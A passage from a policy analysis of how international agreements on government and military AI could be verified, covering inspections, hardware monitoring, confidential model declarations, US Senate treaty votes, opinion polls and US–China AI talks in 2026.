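Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the approaches they studied need years of research first. The estimate for the six-layer scheme is similar. The methods based on people could start at short notice, but their reliability is unclear. Governments could probably get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Shih and colleagues, writing in November 2026, say only that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will take more research and testing.

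The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American group that published the draft agreement, is more optimistic. It believes the plan would be technically sufficient today, although governments do not yet have the political will for it. Much of the difference comes from how the plan would handle immature technology. Inspectors would stay at the data centres, and any computer they could not check would have to be switched off. A company might tolerate that for a while, but it is hard to imagine the Pentagon or the PLA switching off a command system because a foreign inspector was unsure what it was doing.

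### Military and classified computers

The draft covers military computers but would allow lighter inspection of them. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. Its notes acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that different rules for different sites could look unfair. A closed state could exploit the lighter rules by classifying more of its data centres as sensitive. An open state could do the same, though its legislators and companies might ask why a commercial site had been reclassified as military.

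Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to build AI data centres inside sensitive military installations, so that inspectors can examine the chips without also learning about the installations. This advice would be harder for armed forces to follow than for a commercial laboratory training a large model, because armed forces want AI on the networks where they keep their secrets. The Pentagon, for example, plans to train models on classified data in secure, government-owned data centres.

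In the six-layer scheme, classified work is difficult to verify mostly because data must be stored. A verifier that wants to rerun part of a military's work needs the original data, which could include intelligence reports. The proposed safeguards include encrypting the data, keeping it in the owner's country, storing only a small random sample and deleting it after a few days. These would reduce the risk of a leak, but a security service might still object to keeping copies of its most sensitive questions for a foreign test.

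The draft treaty provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. The country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials can search vehicles leaving the site, a sensible precaution because two servers would fit in a van. But the treaty's Executive Council must approve the inspection unanimously, and its initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. This formally equal veto would help a closed state more, because an open state that blocked an inspection would still face scrutiny from its own reporters.

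### What hardware checks can miss

The PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s in May 2025 could have kept them off the register under the draft agreement, which covers only clusters of more than sixteen. The six-layer scheme would be even less likely to detect them, because it covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

According to the draft's notes, sixteen chips would need about two years to reach the amount of computation at which training becomes illegal. Running a finished model takes much less computation. At 20% of their rated speed, sixteen H100s could process roughly two billion tokens, or word fragments, a day with a model of 70 billion parameters. An intelligence agency could use that capacity to read a great many intercepted messages.

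Copying is another problem, because a government can train a model on a monitored computer, then run a copy of its files elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest security measures to stop the files leaving the data centre, but these would have to work even against the government that runs it. They would not help with models that are already public. For the powerful ones, the draft agreement limits only further training, on the premise that nobody can stop people using them.

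Sensors may also fail to detect a forbidden use of a permitted machine. They can help distinguish training from running a finished model, partly because training moves much more data between chips. Governments could fit slow network connections that make large-scale training impractical, but a permitted model would still run on them, whatever the military used it for. To learn how the model was being used, a verifier would have to examine its inputs and outputs, which are what a military most wants to hide.

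Two parts of the six-layer scheme might eventually cover smaller uses of the most powerful models. Security features in chips could encrypt a model so that only monitored chips could run it, and network taps could help track where the model went. Both need a lot more development, and a government could avoid them by running an ordinary public model on older chips.

### Equal inspections or extra inspections?

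The simplest remedy for unequal openness is to give both sides the same inspection rights. The earlier model used invented detection chances of 60% for the open state and 5% for the closed one. If inspections add an independent 50% chance of finding a hidden AI model, those chances rise to 80% and about 53%. Equal inspections would therefore halve the gap, from 55 percentage points to about 27.

A closed state might refuse inspections because they would reveal more new information about it than about an open state. This was one of the problems with Eisenhower's Open Skies plan. The two sides could limit what inspectors learn, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the X-ray device in the INF Treaty. A trusted computing cluster that releases only "pass" or "fail" would also do this. But the verification equipment could contain hidden tools for spying or sabotage. *Verifying International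 Agreements on AI* recommends that both governments examine the design and that the host country take apart a random sample of the devices.

To raise the closed state's figure to 80% as well, inspections there would need a 79% chance of success. The closed state would have to accept more visits or grant better access than the open state. Beijing would probably call such a treaty discriminatory, and equal treatment matters in negotiations even when its effects are unequal.

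Both governments might find it easier to accept a common rule that requires extra checks wherever satellites, public records and other outside information cannot confirm a declaration. Most of the extra visits would be in the closed state, but the rule would also apply to secret American sites, and Washington would probably object to that.

The closed state could also receive something in return for accepting verification. The six-layer paper suggests that if governments could verify how exported chips were used, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries. The United States could sell China more advanced chips on condition that China accepted monitoring of them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the state that is harder to watch would get a larger share of the benefits. This would work best for commercial data centres, because the PLA would have strong reasons to keep its most sensitive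 models on Chinese chips.

### Confidential declarations

Governments could exchange their lists privately, which would protect an open state from embarrassment at home and keep terrorists and third countries from learning what it has. The rival would still see any locations on the list, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

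Keeping the lists confidential would prevent the press from helping to check an open state's list, as with restricted returns under the Biological Weapons Convention. A closed state's list would be about as hard to check as before, so both sides might end up equally unconvinced. Staff could make up for some of the loss by checking the list in private meetings with the verifier, and legislators and inspectors general with clearances could also read it. A government could give the verifier a hash of the full list at the start, so that it could not quietly change an entry after a leak. If a model was missing from the list from the beginning, these measures would reveal it only if somebody knew about it.

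### Limits that outsiders can check

Governments could instead agree only to limits that they can verify without much help. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where verification would have required intrusive inspections. An article on AI limits in War on the Rocks draws on that episode and describes monitoring computing power as "moderately transparent", because data centres and their power supplies are visible.

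For AI, such a limit might apply only to sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips, which even a closed state would struggle to hide. Unequal transparency would matter less because neither side would depend on the other's newspapers or whistleblowers. But the agreement would leave out nearly everything this kind of declaration is supposed to cover. A military could run hundreds of models on smaller computers without declaring any of them, much as the superpowers went on testing nuclear bombs underground.

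Governments can start with a narrow limit and expand it later. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not take effect until 1990, after they had negotiated better verification. Governments may not have that long with AI. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and progress may now be faster. At that rate, work that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years and 1,200 in four, which is close to the size at which, according to the draft's notes, it becomes uncertain whether intelligence agencies could find the site.

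## What votes, polls and official positions show about acceptance

Since 1972 the US Senate has approved nearly every major arms control treaty that reached a final vote, including one with the Soviet Union in 1988. Senators often complained about cheating but seldom argued that the United States should refuse a treaty because its own press and Congress made the country easier to monitor. Opinion polls similarly show that large majorities distrust the other side and that large majorities want agreements with it anyway.

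### Five treaties in the Senate

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the U.S. senators voting, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. For each treaty below, the United States had to judge whether states more closed than itself were complying.

| Treaty | Year | Senate result | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | 1979–80 | No vote | Soviet advantage in large missiles, verification, Afghanistan |
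| INF Treaty | 1988 | 93–5 | Undeclared missiles, the military balance in Europe |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 74–26 | Cheating, states outside the treaty, burdens on US companies |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1999 | 48–51 | Reliability of US weapons, undetected small tests |
| New START | 2010 | 71–26 | Missile defence, modernisation, weaker inspections |

SALT II is the hardest case to interpret. The Foreign Relations Committee endorsed the treaty by nine votes to six in November 1979, but President Carter asked the Senate to postpone debate after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted on it. Dewey thought that doubts about verification played a crucial part in the treaty's failure. But senators had also attacked its terms, which let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large missiles, a kind the United States did not have. The invasion then gave them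 a reason to distrust the Soviet government regardless of the treaty's terms.

In the SALT II talks, the Soviet Union made the unusual concession of providing official figures for its bombers and missile launchers. The head of the Soviet delegation told his American counterpart that this had "repealed four hundred years of Russian history," according to Krass's chapter for SIPRI. The United States, the more open of the two states, failed to ratify the treaty.

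Only five senators voted against the INF Treaty. One of them, Jesse Helms, argued that Moscow might have declared too few of its SS-20 missiles. In 1990 the new East German government revealed a different omission. The Soviet Union had supplied East Germany with shorter-range SS-23 missiles and had not mentioned them to American negotiators. Two years later the Senate approved the next big nuclear treaty, START I, by 93 votes to 6. The proven omission had not turned senators against declarations, although the vote is an imperfect test because the Soviet Union had dissolved by then.

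Of the five, the Chemical Weapons Convention is the most similar to an agreement on AI, because it covers materials that ordinary companies use. Governments have to declare their weapons and relevant factories, which international inspectors visit. Dick Cheney, a former defense secretary, argued that the countries likely to comply were no threat and that the dangerous ones would cheat. Other opponents warned that inspectors would burden American companies and take their trade secrets.

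The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention but attached 28 conditions. One bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. A 1998 law also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exemption. Because Congress took so long to pass that law, the United States did not declare its industrial sites until 2000, about three years late.

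The same could easily happen with an AI agreement. The Senate might approve a declaration of government models but let the president leave out anything too sensitive to reveal, which could include most of what runs on classified networks. The United States would then have accepted the agreement without exposing much.

The test ban was the only outright defeat. Its opponents argued that the United States might need to test its own ageing weapons, and that Russia or China could hide very small explosions. In 1987 Dewey had given a similar example, in which the United States obeyed a test ban while the Soviets kept testing undetected, so only Moscow could modernise its weapons.

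New START gave each side 18 on-site inspections a year, according to a Voice of the People briefing for survey respondents. Critics said this was too few, but missile defence and money for new American weapons were at least as prominent in the debate.

The margins are also evidence against the idea that unequal openness decides these votes. The INF Treaty received 27 more votes than it needed, the Chemical Weapons Convention seven more and New START six more. Support shrank between 1988 and 2010 even though Russia in 2010 was easier to study than the Soviet Union. Party politics explains the change better. A Republican president negotiated the INF Treaty, while every vote against New START came from a Republican while a Democrat was president.

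Presidents don't usually send the Senate agreements that they oppose or expect it to reject. The George W. Bush administration, for example, rejected the inspection protocol for biological weapons before senators could vote on it. Senate votes therefore understate how often an open society refuses an agreement, and the officials who refuse one may never have to explain their decision in a public debate.

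### Telling the objections apart

Opponents usually raised several complaints at once, so it is easy to overcount objections to unequal openness. If the United States had been as secretive as the Soviet Union, nobody could have complained that Americans were easier to watch, but senators would have feared hidden Soviet missiles just as much. If the Soviet Union had instead been as open as the United States, the fear of cheating would have faded too, but senators who wanted more American weapons, or no dealings with communists, would still have voted no.

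By this test, most of the arguments in the table have nothing to do with American openness. Helms's doubts about the SS-20s concerned Soviet secrecy, and the argument that the United States might need nuclear tests concerned the limit itself. The complaint about chemical companies is more relevant, since an honest country with a large chemical industry must declare more and receive more inspectors than a country that lies. But the companies feared foreign inspectors rather than American auditors or newspapers.

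Dewey did make the argument about openness, but as a reason for tougher verification rather than for staying out of treaties. In *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (1985), US Air Force colonel Richard Shearer described the United States as even more exposed than Dewey had. He thought it would be nearly impossible for the United States to develop and deploy a banned weapon in secret, partly because Congress would never pay for it. He therefore found it understandable that Soviet leaders saw little need for strong verification on both sides.

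Shearer wanted the United States to become even more open. He suggested ways it could benefit from admitting Soviet inspectors without requiring Moscow to do the same, in the hope of getting the Soviets used to inspections. An official who passed his monograph to the director of the CIA was unconvinced, and wondered why anybody would want an agreement that depended on inspections with a country so "neurotic about secrecy and deception". The official's objection was not about what Soviet inspectors might see.

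Western European democracies had free newspapers and elected parliaments, as the United States did, yet Krass found that Europeans mostly regarded verification as an American problem. When the Reagan administration accused Moscow of breaking earlier agreements, the Pentagon official Richard Perle complained that some allies didn't take the violations as seriously as Washington did. If openness alone made a society reluctant, Europeans should have been nearly as worried as Americans. They had less at stake, because most of the agreements limited American and Soviet weapons, but the difference still suggests that American politics mattered more than openness.

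### Unverifiability as an excuse

People who say an agreement can't be verified may be people who would oppose it anyway. Krass gives the example of the Reagan administration, which called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable. An analysis he quotes found that many of the officials involved opposed "the very concept" of such a pact. Other analysts made a strong case that a ban would be highly verifiable.

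During the SALT I talks, President Nixon seems to have made inspections a condition that he expected the Soviets to reject. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, recalled that Nixon told the delegation to insist on inspections if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with several warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow was unlikely to agree.

The American nuclear weapons laboratories had a more direct interest in the outcome. In 1959 and 1960, scientists who opposed a test ban proposed that a cheater could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This became one of the most popular arguments against a ban. Years later, a scientist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory argued against a ban to a scientific audience on grounds of military security and technical progress, without mentioning verification.

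The muffling argument could still have been right, and Krass accepts that many concerns about verification were sincere. The American position in the test-ban talks of the early 1960s looks sincere in at least one respect. The United States first demanded 20 on-site inspections a year and gradually came down to seven, while a growing number of American experts thought the Soviet offer of three would be enough. But Krass cautions that the two sides were further apart than the difference between seven and three.

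How often a government called for inspections is also weak evidence of whether it would accept them. In a compilation of proposals that Krass cites, 20 of 22 American proposals and six of nine Soviet ones included intrusive monitoring. Some of these proposals were never meant to succeed. The former CIA director William Colby doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would welcome Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops, although American negotiators had been demanding similar access in the Soviet Union for decades.

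An opponent of AI declarations could demand proof that no undeclared model is running on any classified server, which no existing method can provide. The demand might be sincere, so it would be worth asking what weaker evidence would be enough, such as checks on large computers plus private interviews with staff. If the opponent can't describe any acceptable evidence, they are probably objecting to something other than the lack of proof.

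### Distrust in the polls

Most Americans distrusted Moscow in 1986. Dewey cites a poll in which 65% did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word, and a Gallup poll in which 81% believed it had not lived up to SALT II. The Senate approved the INF Treaty less than two years later. Neither question measured support for a treaty, and a person who distrusts a rival may reasonably want an agreement with inspections for that reason.

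More recent polls support this reading. The National Interest's *America and Russia Must Agree to Avoid a New Arms Race* reports that 78% of Americans saw Russia as a rival rather than a partner, but supporters of every party wanted new limits. When New START expired in February 2026, 91% of Americans and 89% of Trump voters favoured capping the American and Russian arsenals, according to NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?*. NTI campaigns for arms control and helped to commission that poll. But Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, researchers at a peace research centre in Prague, found similar support across party lines. Their working paper on American attitudes put support for arms control talks with Russia and China at 84–88%, though many of the same respondents worried that the two countries would break their promises.

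This support may be shallow, because most people know little about the subject. Smetana and colleagues found limited knowledge of specific agreements, and respondents in all five countries covered by ELISS's *Public Support for Nuclear Arms Control* (2024) said they knew rather little about nuclear arms control. Their opinions can therefore depend heavily on how a pollster asks the question.

Two polls about the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty found different levels of Republican support. The National Interest reports that 54% of Americans opposed the withdrawal and 73% of Republicans supported it. *Americans on Nuclear Weapons*, a University of Maryland survey, found that two-thirds of Americans opposed it, including a majority of Republicans. The Maryland survey offered respondents the alternative of staying in the treaty and working harder with Russia on both sides' concerns. Many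 Republicans apparently supported the president's decision but preferred another option when they heard one.

Survey experiments can test such effects more directly, by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve tested support for hypothetical climate agreements in the United States, Britain, France and Germany in 2013. People preferred agreements that included more countries and a small penalty for missing targets. Reciprocity matters to voters, and they seem to like some enforcement. But neither experiment tested whether support changes when people are told that one side would be easier to watch than the other.

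Polls show broad support for AI safety and less agreement about competing with China. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development.

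People find it harder to decide whether to restrict AI when the question mentions losing to a rival. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were split on whether the United States should slow down if it might fall behind. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found majority support for stricter rules in an April 2026 survey that posed a similar trade-off. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that Democrats were more supportive of international coordination and Republicans were more supportive of export controls.

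The most direct question about an agreement with China comes from an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% of 750 Republican voters supported President Trump negotiating one, and 9% opposed it. But the question included the claims that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules" and that America, not China, would set the global standard, so a voter who would reject any real compromise could easily say yes. It also didn't mention verification or suggest that the United States would have to disclose anything.

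### What Moscow and Beijing have objected to

Soviet officials consistently argued against early transparency on the grounds that monitoring without disarmament is spying. In the test-ban talks of the late 1950s, the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin compared the American approach to arguing over how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. He wanted the two sides to agree on what to ban before they discussed how to verify compliance.

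In 1961 the Americans wanted to verify both the weapons each side gave up and those it kept. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, replied that Moscow favoured strict control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments."

A list of government AI models with no limits attached would be the kind of agreement Zorin refused, because it would reveal what each side still had without restricting either. Many people in open states see declarations as a modest first step, since states would have to share information but not give anything up. A closed state that reasons as the Soviet Union did would see them as the most suspicious kind of agreement, though it might accept a list more readily if the agreement also placed real limits on the other side.

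The Soviet Union objected even to voluntary measures. In the mid-1980s, NATO countries proposed confidence-building measures at a conference in Stockholm. Krass quotes an article in a Soviet military journal that called such transparency "legitimized espionage" and said it would help NATO aim its missiles. The transparency–security trade-off made this objection partly reasonable, but in 1986, at the same conference, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections of military activities.

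Chinese diplomats have long argued in nuclear talks that nobody should expect equal disclosure from states with very unequal arsenals. They also say a state should be open about its intentions, as China says it is with its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Secrecy protects a small force, as it did the Soviet Union's in 1955. In 2020 the Chinese arms control official Fu Cong said that if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, China "would be happy to participate the next day" in talks with Washington and Moscow, but that he knew this would not happen.

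This argument applies better to data centres than to models, because a missile can destroy a data centre, but a government can keep copies of a model on other computers. A list of models would be more likely to embarrass a weaker state than to leave it defenceless, because it would show how far behind the state was or how heavily it relied on foreign technology. China may also become less worried if it catches up. Krass observed that the Soviet Union had come to accept satellite reconnaissance by the time it considered itself the military equal of the United States.

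### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

In talks between the United States and China so far, the United States, the more open state, has been the one asking for more transparency. In September 2026 it proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency". When Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House later that week, they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

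According to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the American and Chinese governments described the meeting differently. The United States announced both the dialogue and the channel. China said that the countries "can continue their dialogue" and that AI must stay under human control. Lonergan notes that the arrangements have no verification or enforcement and classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

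Even an incident channel could expose the United States and China unequally, since an unreported American failure would be more likely to reach the press than a Chinese one. American officials proposed the channel anyway, presumably because they expected to learn more from it than they would lose.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first described the scope as "any military decisions" and then as major military operations. The difference is large, because an army can choose thousands of individual targets within one operation. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military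 AI* (2026).

A promise of human control would be harder to check than a list of models. With Israel's Lavender system, a human approved each strike, but often after only about 20 seconds, and outsiders know this only because officers disclosed it.

At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions partly resemble those of 1961. The United States wants to know more about what China is doing without accepting many limits, and China is more comfortable with shared principles than with disclosure.

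In September, 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with China that would include ways to verify it, and to consider a mutual pause in development. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the senators were unsure how consistently China applied its own AI rules. They treated that as a reason to negotiate technical checks and cited the treaties with the Soviet Union as a precedent. A treaty could need 67 votes in the Senate, about four times the number who signed on to the request.

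On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as well as large democracies, so democratic and authoritarian governments would have to accept the same text. Disclosing incidents is a much smaller commitment than listing every model a government runs. The independent checks could go further, but only if they cover governments' own systems as well as companies'.

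### Who objects to AI declarations now

Hardly anyone in public life now opposes AI declarations specifically because democracies are more exposed. Dodge and Hochberg come closest, but they object that American law would force the United States to comply, not that American auditors or reporters would give secrets to Beijing.

Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, makes a similar point about nuclear weapons in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, writing that the Soviets cheated and exploited the American habit of complying. But he gives this only one sentence in a long essay. He mostly argues that China and Russia want to overturn an international order that the United States wants to keep, so agreements cannot reconcile the two sides. He would presumably object to agreements even if China and Russia published everything, since he doubts that more transparency would change their aims.

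Political scientists also expect resistance for reasons that have little to do with openness. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) thinks that a significant group in Congress would oppose any nuclear agreement as not worth the concessions. He also argues that leaders have not felt enough danger to want one. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that an AI pact could work without trust, but that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. China could demand verification for this reason as easily as the United States could.

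The lack of public objections is weak evidence of acceptance, because no government has yet proposed declaring its military AI models, so the public has had no plan to oppose. Intelligence agencies, which have the most to lose, also have little reason to object in public. They could object to an AI declaration in private, as officials did to the biological weapons protocol in 2001, and voters might hear only that the declaration was unverifiable.

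The form of the agreement will also affect whose approval it needs. A president does not need 67 senators for a voluntary exchange of lists, just as Trump did not need them for the incident channel. Krass describes an intermediate route that Nixon used in 1972, when simple majorities in both houses of Congress approved a temporary limit on missiles. Carter considered the same route for SALT II but feared that senators would accuse him of bypassing them. A voluntary exchange would be the easiest to start, but it would probably give the United States less access to Chinese sites than a treaty would, and a later president could end it without anyone's approval.
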